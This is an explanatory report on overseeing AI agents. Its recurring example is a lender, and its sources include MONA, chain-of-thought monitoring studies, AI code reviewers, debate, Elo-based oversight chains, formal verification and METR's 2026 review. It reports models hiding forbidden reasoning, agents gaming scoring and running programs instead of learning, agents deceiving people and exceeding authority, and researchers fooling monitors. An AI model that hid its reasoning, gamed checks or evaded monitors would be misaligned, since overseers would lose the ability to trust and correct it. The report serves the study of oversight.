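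The researchers had rigged the correct answers. In 70% of cases the answer agreed with the applicant's finances, accepting people whose income exceeded their expenses and refusing the rest. In every case it accepted Welsh applicants and refused English ones. The model earned 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so without using nationality it could average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

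With ordinary training, the model scored more than 0.4 even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English teacher with the same figures had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score fell sharply.

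With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no real difference. Both versions had received the same rewards from the same monitor, but under MONA the reward for the final decision did not affect how the model learned to write summaries.

The monitor itself contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so the model gained points for mentioning nationality. Ordinary training still produced a model that hid nationality in the tone.

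MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. The researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide, and used the outcome as the approval score. The model in training then learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would reach the rewarded decision. A manager at the lender could make the same mistake by approving whatever steps had recently accompanied profitable loans.

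With MONA, agreement with the answers in this experiment was 70% instead of a possible 100%. The researchers preferred the lower score here because the extra points came from discrimination. In other work, the extra points could come from a brilliant idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as superb. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move very difficult to learn, since no overseer would have approved it in advance.

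How much a company would lose by judging steps instead of results depends on its overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Nobody has measured this loss in a real business. The researchers advised developers to monitor the systems of early 2025 more closely instead of using MONA, because they thought those systems were too weak to justify it.

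### The case for reading a model's reasoning

A lender that buys a finished model cannot choose how the developer trained it, but it may be able to read the model's chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for doing so in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, who do not often sign the same recommendations.

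The argument rests on the limited amount of computation a language model can do before it produces each token. To solve a problem that needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text works as its memory. A model planning something complicated and harmful would therefore have to write at least part of the plan where people could see it. Models also often write down their intentions even when they don't need to.

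An experiment at OpenAI suggests that cheating by a model is much easier to catch when the monitor can read the model's reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, used one model to monitor another that had learned two ways of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

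Korbak and colleagues describe monitoring a model's written reasoning as imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards. A developer could lose the ability to monitor reasoning this way by training on results until the reasoning drifts away from ordinary language, by rewarding reasoning that looks good, or by adopting designs that reason in lists of numbers, as Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*.

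### What the reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning may read well and still omit what decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's preferred answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

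These figures overstate the problem for monitoring, because a model can follow a hint without writing out its reasoning and so doesn't need to mention the hint. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the harmful task hard enough to require written reasoning. The models then generally revealed what they were doing, and evaded the monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions from people on how to hide it.

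Reading an agent's reasoning would therefore help the lender find some faults more than others. An agent would probably need to keep notes to hide defaults by moving money between hundreds of accounts, but it would not need them to mark down an applicant because of her surname, and its reasoning might discuss only her income.

*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an agent's reasoning is the main clue to bad behavior. If an agent deletes a payslip, the log shows the deletion whatever the agent wrote, but a loan approved for a bad reason looks like any other approval, so a monitor has little besides the reasoning to judge it by.

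### Google's accidental penalty

Punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but wrote about it less.

Google later did this by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any model it released.

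The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often it used words connected with cheating, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of cheating, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to about 80. A manager who tracked the model's words would have seen a 61% improvement while its behaviour got worse.

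In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The reasoning was still of some use, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But a monitor would have missed more of them than before, and nobody had intended to teach the model to hide anything. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

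As in the loan experiment, the model kept the forbidden subject out of its text but continued to use it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They conclude that developers who use a monitor's verdicts as rewards should not combine them with ordinary long-term training unless they are prepared to accept hidden reasoning.

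A developer can still reward good steps without doing this damage by scoring the agent's actions, such as whether it opened the payslip before confirming the income, and leaving its private reasoning out of the score. This is difficult because a model trained to write acceptable reports may carry that habit into its reasoning.

### The AI Security Institute's findings

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that people can tell from its actions, output and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. On 2 December 2026 the institute published results from its pre-release tests of leading models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

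One of these properties is the need to write things down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

This weakens the main argument for reading the chain of thought. The result from Emmons and colleagues holds for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning, and by this measure the limit on what models can do without writing it out has risen almost sevenfold. A single loan decision is probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so an agent running on such a model may not need to write down what influenced its decision.

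Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as more important than ever because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. The lender can still find problems by reading a model's written chain of thought, but with each new model, a chain of thought that shows no problems is weaker evidence that there are none.

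### When every step looks sound

A person may be unable to judge a piece of work even if every step in it is honest. A mathematical proof can be judged one step at a time, because it is valid if every step is valid, even if no reader can hold all of it in mind. Most business decisions can't be judged this way.

A household might have $600 a month left after its bills. The lender's rule allows repayments of up to 40% of that, or $240. Four members of the household apply separately on the same afternoon, and four agents each approve a loan with repayments of $200. Every agent confirmed the household's income and applied the rule correctly, and anyone who read one of the files would approve each step. Together, the repayments come to $800 a month, which is $200 more than the household has left.

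The lender can fix this by adding a step that checks for other applications from the same address. But somebody has to think of that step first, and they will most likely discover it is missing by noticing that such households default. People who judge the steps therefore still need results to find out which steps are missing.

The lender's discrimination against people who send money abroad would have been harder to catch by reviewing steps, because the pattern existed only across thousands of separate judgements. If the agents had followed a written rule, a review could have caught the problem, because someone would have had to approve "refuse applicants who send money abroad".

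Long chains of steps also leave many opportunities for error. Each of the lender's decisions has about 100 logged actions. If reviewers and their tools make sure that 99.9% of actions are sound, and errors are independent, the share of decisions with at least one unsound action is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

or about 950 decisions a day. Raising the standard to 99.99% would cut this to about 100. Many of these errors would do no harm, and later steps would correct some of them, but a process that looks almost flawless one step at a time can still produce a lot of faulty decisions.

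The 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic are a more hopeful example, because the company could both inspect individual fixes and see that errors had fallen. It needed both kinds of evidence, since fixes that looked fine might have achieved nothing, and errors might have appeared to fall only because Claude had switched off the error reports.

### What understandable steps cost

Limiting agents to work that people can approve means losing some good ideas along with the bad ones. The lender's thousand draft policies can help estimate this tradeoff. Suppose that the staff can understand only 100 of them, that these 100 are on average as good as the rest, and that the staff would reject any of the 100 with a serious fault.

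If none of the policies has a fault that hugely inflates its projected profit, choosing the best-looking of all 1,000 gains the lender $2.3 million a year over the average policy. Choosing from only the 100 that staff can understand gains $1.8 million, so insisting on understanding costs the lender half a million dollars a year. If one policy in 1,000 has such a fault, choosing from all 1,000 gains only $0.8 million on average. Choosing from the 100 still gains about $1.8 million, so the lender makes about a million dollars a year more by insisting on understanding.

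The answer therefore depends on how likely it is that the measure of success contains a rare, large error, and on who bears the consequences. Competition makes the restriction harder to keep, because a rival that skips it will look more successful every year until its fault comes to light, and the lender's owners may not wait that long. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this kind of pressure on most digital systems, and think it will weaken as process-based systems improve.

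There are also tasks that nobody knows how to divide into understandable steps. An experienced researcher, for example, may choose an experiment on a hunch she cannot explain. If AI systems develop better hunches than people, a company that accepts only explained choices will lose some of the benefit. This matters less for the lender than for OpenBrain, because lenders generally have to give rejected applicants a reason anyway.

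### Judging people by process and by outcome

Long before AI, employers had to choose whether to judge human staff on their steps or their results, and psychologists have compared the two in experiments. Much of the early research favoured judging people on how they reached a decision. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) found that people who expected to be judged this way were less inclined to put more money into a failing product than people who expected to be judged on the result. Someone judged only on results has a reason to gamble on rescuing a bad investment.

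Later experiments found limits to the benefit of having people justify their process. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people predict an outcome from several pieces of information. Those who had to justify their process did better when each piece added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when one piece changed the meaning of another. Having to explain themselves made people more analytical, but analysing one piece at a time did not help when the answer depended on the combination. The four loans to one household are a problem of this second type.

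The study closest to the lender's work is *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). It lasted ten months and randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. The accuracy group made better forecasts than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. The group that answered for both was more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

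These findings apply only loosely to AI. A forecaster judged on results wants to be right and can do little to change the events being forecast, while the lender's agents can alter the default figures. People are also guided by conscience and concern for their reputation, however their employer judges them. Still, the tournament suggests that a company that never looks at results will stop learning, even if its procedures are excellent.

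The lender could use both kinds of evidence but keep them separate. Staff would approve or reject steps without looking at what each loan earned. Two years later, when the defaults came in, staff would use that data to revise the written rules for what counts as a good step. Results would then influence the agents only through rules that a person had understood and agreed to, though those rules would always be about two years out of date.

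## Using AI reviewers and formal proofs to check AI work

The lender's staff can read only 200 of each day's 10,000 decisions, but an AI reviewer could read them all. Companies use AI to check work mainly because it can review more than people can. Anthropic did so when human review began to slow down its engineering.

Someone then has to check the reviewer. Researchers call methods for supervising a more capable system "scalable oversight". One proposal is a chain, in which a person checks a model simple enough to understand, that model checks a slightly stronger one, and so on up to a system that no person could understand. A person can trust the final system only if every check in the chain is reliable. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain relies on a short chain when it uses Agent-2 to check Agent-3.

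### An AI reviewer for every code change

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes the reviewer that the company runs on nearly every change to its own code. A team of agents looks for bugs, tries to confirm each one to rule out false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the reviewer. One comment flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks, a problem the engineer later said they would not have caught.

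Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, which suggests that it raises few false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many bugs it misses, but a retrospective test gives some evidence. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users.

Catching a third of those bugs would have been a real gain, because all of them had got past the engineers who wrote the code and whatever checks the company had at the time. But the reviewer would have missed the rest. The test also doesn't show what share of all bugs the reviewer catches, because it covered only bugs that had been missed and had caused trouble.

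The result is weaker evidence about new code written by Claude. Anthropic attributes the code in the test to its engineers, who probably make different mistakes than Claude does. When Claude both writes and reviews a change, it may overlook the same problem twice. Anthropic could measure this by counting the incidents caused by Claude-written changes that the reviewer passed.

An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25, so reviewing all the lender's decisions would cost $150,000–250,000 a day. Having employees read them all would cost $320,000 a day, or $32 a case. A loan file may need much less work than a code change, but a cheaper review would probably find fewer problems.

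AI reviewers can also find more problems than people can check and fix. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 91%. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, and the projects had adopted only 97 fixes.

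### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers use weak-to-strong supervision to study one step in the chain of oversight on a small scale. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, making some mistakes. Researchers then train a larger model on those labels. They hope the larger model already has most of the knowledge the task requires, so that even flawed labels are enough to bring it out. But if the small model's mistakes follow a pattern, the larger model may learn that pattern too.

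Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between the two models the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the larger model, the student, reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

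On this measure, Anthropic's AI agents reached 97% in April 2026, while two human researchers reached 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, while nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 took five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 75% of the gap, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched the larger model's own grouping of them.

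The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly. Still, the experiment has not shown that a weak supervisor can train the kind of model companies use.

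The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they changed the answer to a single question and used the new score to work out which answer was right. When the task was to judge whether programs were correct, they ran the programs instead of learning from the weak teacher. The researchers had tried to make the tests hard to exploit, but the agents found new tricks after the researchers patched some of the old ones.

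Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them themselves. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public tests for faults such as deception and flattery, so AI is already helping to develop methods that people might use to oversee it.

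### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. At the lender, one agent might argue that a payslip is genuine and another that it is forged. If the second agent pointed out that the tax on the payslip didn't match the salary, an employee would only have to check that calculation instead of reading a hundred logged actions. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

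In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested debate with language models as the two debaters and the judge. The debaters argued for three rounds, and the judge then picked a side without seeing the source material. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading the judge as debaters. This is promising because it suggests that a good judge can keep up with more capable debaters. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, the models' general ability made little difference.

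Debate could fail if the two AIs cooperated to deceive the judge, or if some false claims were easier to argue for than the truth. At the lender, it would also fail if neither AI noticed that the payslip was forged.

### How far a chain can reach

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of checkers would work. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict the result of a game. If the checker has rating G and the system trying to get past it has rating H, the checker's chance of winning is

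1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the checker wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at checking or evading, which can differ from general ability. To estimate how that skill relates to general ability, Engels and colleagues had models of varying ability play four games against each other. They then calculated the chance of overseeing, through a series of steps, a system 400 points above the first checker in general ability. A system that passes one step becomes the checker in the next, and every step has to succeed. The calculation used the best number of steps for each game.

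| Game | What the checker had to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The success rates generally fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. The rate for debate looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

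Adding models to a chain of AI reviewers helps only if checking is easier than evading. Suppose a checker has a 400-point Elo advantage over an equally capable evader, and both skills rise point for point with general ability. If the system being overseen is 400 points more capable than the first checker, the gap cancels the advantage, and a direct check works 50% of the time. Putting one model halfway between them splits the gap into two steps of 200 points. Each check then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each check succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If checkers had no advantage, a direct check would work 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

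Of the four games, the backdoor game is the most like reviewing AI-written code. More capable models succeeded more often, mostly because their altered programs worked rather than because they hid the fault better. The backdoors were simple enough that people would often have noticed them, and all the models dated from early 2025 or before.

In every game, researchers had also told one side to evade the checker, so the percentages do not predict how often an AI reviewer would miss an honest mistake at the lender. They do show that a chain of checkers can be weak even when each one is nearly as capable as the system it checks.

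### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A company can also have several AIs review the same work. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same fault only

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, they still miss 10% together, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of the lender's serious errors are of a kind no reviewer notices, and each reviewer independently misses another 5%. The table shows how many of the year's 2,500 serious errors would get past every reviewer.

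| Number of reviewers | Independent mistakes | Half of each reviewer's misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 25 | 132 | 250 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 125 | 250 |

In the middle column, a second reviewer nearly halves the number of missed errors, but a third makes little difference, and even a hundred reviewers would miss 125. If the staff assumed that the reviewers were independent, they would expect two reviewers together to miss about 25 errors a year, when the true number is five times as high.

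Two copies of the same model are likely to share many blind spots. In the April experiment, agents that could choose their own research directions soon converged on a few approaches. Agents that started with different directions stayed more varied and got better results. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns the ideas agents had, not the faults they missed.

The lender could measure how often both reviewers miss the same errors by planting 1,000 errors in a set of files and giving the files to each of them. If each reviewer missed 100 errors and their misses were independent, about ten errors would get past both. If 50 got past both, the second reviewer would be catching only 50 of the 100 errors the first one missed, instead of about 90.

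Using models from different developers might reduce the overlap, though they may have learned from much of the same text. Giving the reviewers different evidence should help more. One could read the payslip while the other compared the claimed salary with deposits recorded by the applicant's bank. The second reviewer should also not see the first one's verdict, because agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied work that had already passed.

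### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Formal verification replaces the reviewer's opinion with a mathematical proof. Someone writes a precise statement of what a program must do, called a specification, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the program always does it. A separate program, the proof checker, checks that each step follows from the previous ones.

An AI that nobody trusts can write the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that experts can verify. A person therefore has to understand the statement being proved, but not the proof.

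Mathematics provides the clearest examples. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a complete, computer-checkable proof of 13 million lines. Mathematicians already understood a human proof of the theorem.

In November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of code that nobody yet understands. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, is more confident in this proof than in any other he has seen. Lean's shared library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, so Claude could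 not have changed the question to make it easier.

Without such a definition, someone has to check that the proof addresses the intended claim. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 proof files OpenAI released in October, or 13%, did not state the theorem their paper claimed.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the method to ordinary software. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

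Tests like these can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. There are about 10²⁴ different inputs just ten bytes long, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 38 million years to try them all.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports Claude's proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of the libraries, and the work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 for each test program. That is far too much for anyone to read, but a person can understand the guarantee in a minute.

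The guarantee is also limited to those test programs, running on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, and the libraries may have other bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with one important kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a program that charged every borrower twice the correct interest might run for years without crashing.

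### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot determine whether a specification expresses what people wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI added the condition that *x* be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement never applies, and a checker will accept a proof of it.

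Tolmach and Klaus work for a formal verification company, so they have an interest in showing that formal verification needs experts, but they also cite outside research. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements were valid code, but only 60.5% meant what was intended. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Adding an AI reviewer therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

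An AI can also write a faulty description of the program itself. When researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database coordinated its copies, it essentially reproduced the textbook method, which had little in common with the real code. The description passed every check, but a proof based on it would have verified the textbook method rather than the database.

A high verification rate can mislead people, as any metric can. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for simple tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal condition on their result, so Dafny had proved, for example, that they would eventually stop, but not that they gave the right answer. Only 1.9% referred to a definition in a separate specification, though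 Vempaty and colleagues caution that a program without such a reference can still include a meaningful condition. They attribute the problem to the use of a single verification rate, not to the method that produced the programs.

They also built a stricter system that requires this reference. Even then, 11–15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program can return 0 and still pass verification.

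The lender could catch many such mistakes by testing a specification on decisions it already knows are right or wrong. The specification should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. One that accepts every decision is too weak. If no application could ever satisfy the specification's conditions, the proof doesn't apply to any real case.

### Which of the lender's rules a computer can prove

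The four loans to one household are a good case for formal verification. The lender could require that total repayments for one address never exceed 40% of what the household has left each month. An extra check for other applications would usually enforce this limit. But if four agents checked at the same moment, before any had recorded a loan, each would find nothing and approve its own loan.

Tests can easily miss a fault that depends on such exact timing. TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time, suits this kind of problem. Wayne (2026) explains in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+ treats each possible run of a system as a sequence of states and can express that something is always true or eventually becomes true. The lender could use it to check a design against every order in which the four agents might act, but would still have to make sure the code followed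 the design.

Wayne also warns that people can verify a property only if they can state it, and that TLA+ cannot express some properties. Likewise, only some of the lender's requirements can be stated formally.

| Requirement | Can the lender prove it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repayments for one address stay within the 40% limit | Yes | An agent recorded the wrong income |
| Every interest rate comes from the approved table | Yes | The table itself is unfair |
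| Nationality alone never changes a decision | For simple rules, but not for a language model's judgement | Another fact, such as sending money abroad, stands in for nationality |
| Every accepted payslip is genuine | No, because this depends on facts outside the software | A forgery looks perfect |
| Borrowers understand their fees | No, because nobody has defined this precisely enough | The agent's explanation is accurate but confusing |

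The proofs would cover the ordinary software around the agents, not the agents' reasoning. An agent could recommend a loan for any reason, but a verified program would block any payment that broke the 40% limit. Staff could know that this rule held without understanding the agent.

Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that oversight can keep up with AI this way because people write a specification once for a whole class of tasks instead of reviewing each piece of work. Suppose that four of the lender's employees spend 20 working days writing and testing the household rule. In that time they could have read 800 cases, less than a tenth of one day's decisions. The rule would apply to all 2.5 million decisions a year, and if applications doubled, it would cover the extra ones without more work from the staff.

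The rule would not help when an agent mistakes a yearly income for a monthly one. The household would appear to earn twelve times as much as it does, and the verified program would correctly calculate from that figure that the household could afford the loan. A person or another AI still has to compare the recorded income with the payslip to catch the error.

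## Outside inspectors and the power to stop

The lender chooses which rules to prove, which cases to read, which errors to plant and what to tell anyone about the results. An outsider could check those choices. She may have seen the same fault at other lenders, may know methods the staff have never used, and loses nothing by reporting bad news, though she would not necessarily understand the agents better than the staff do. She could have found the lender's discrimination on her first day by asking for approval rates by group.

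To do that, she would need access to the lender's records, and enough expertise to think of the comparison and know what the result means in law. She would also need independence, so that her fee and next contract don't depend on whether the lender likes her answer. If the lender disagreed with her and she had no authority to suspend the agents, she could only write a report, and while the two sides argued the agents would go on refusing 300 people a day whom they would previously have approved.

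### What a company could measure about its own oversight

An inspector can work faster if the company has kept useful figures. Chan and colleagues, who defined the oversight gap, propose 14 measurements for AI developers. Several of these track oversight and, with small changes, would suit other companies.

One is a survey of the people involved in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. They report what oversight they exercised and what AI contributed, such as proposing the options, drafting the memo or making a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The answers are subjective, and staff may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations. Honest staff can also get it wrong. If the lender's directors choose among three policies that the agents picked from a thousand, they may remember the decision as entirely their own.

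Chan and colleagues also propose using software to record how researchers divide their time between their own work and reviewing AI output. A fall in review hours could mean that staff have stopped checking or that better tools have made them faster. Hours are also a poor measure of attention, since an employee can keep a loan file open for 48 minutes and take in none of it. Employees may object to software that monitors their screens all day.

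The most direct way to measure the gap is to check later what review missed. The company takes random samples of AI-produced work, notes whether and how a person reviewed each item, and records any defects found afterwards. Chan and colleagues think this would take more effort than any of their other oversight measures.

It is also easy to misinterpret. Suppose the lender's staff read 200 of the 1,000 cases that the risk score flags each day, and those 1,000 contain eight of the day's ten serious errors. The 200 cases contain 1.6 errors on average, and the staff catch half of them, leaving 0.8, an error rate of 0.4%. The 9,800 unread cases contain the other 8.4 errors, a rate of less than 0.1%. The reviewed cases would have nearly five times the error rate of the unread ones. A manager might conclude that review was doing harm, even though it had halved the errors in the cases staff read.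 The lender could avoid this mistake by choosing at random which flagged cases the staff read, and comparing those cases with the flagged cases left unread.

Companies could also list what their AI systems may do without a person's approval. The owner of PocketOS might have learned from such a list that an agent could delete the database. But the list describes the rules, not what happens in practice. If the lender had a person approve every loan, its list would look reassuring, even though each approval took 58 seconds. Chan and colleagues warn that managers may also grant exceptions easily. A long list of actions that need no approval isn't necessarily alarming if the systems are very reliable.

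A count of the times AI systems tried to subvert a company's work, such as by sabotaging an experiment, is harder to interpret. The count can rise because agents behave worse or because the company gets better at catching them. Even an honest count at OpenAI in June 2026 might have left out the agents' message board, because the people on call thought a hacking test had caused the alert.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading these figures together, since more AI involvement in big decisions is more worrying if defects are rising too. Most of the figures show only what has already happened. The company would also collect nearly all of them itself, and it might understate how much it has automated for fear of government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders corroborate or collect the figures, and that governments set up confidential channels for the most sensitive ones.

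### METR's visit to four AI developers

METR did some of the most extensive outside work of this kind in 2026. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them.

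METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence for a motive was that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

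Some of this work required inside access. The companies shared enough about their models' design for METR to conclude that the best ones could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A METR researcher also spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes, which would have exposed the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that because the models of the time had to write out their plans, they would have great difficulty disabling or fooling the monitors.

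That reassurance may have been out of date by December. AISI had found by then that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems several times longer than earlier models could. The warning about rogue deployments held up better, but it had little effect on events at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of that summer's break-in about a week after METR published the warning, but METR had no one on call there and no say in whether the tests continued.

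### A survey of sixteen employees

METR also reviews the reports that companies write about their own risks. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

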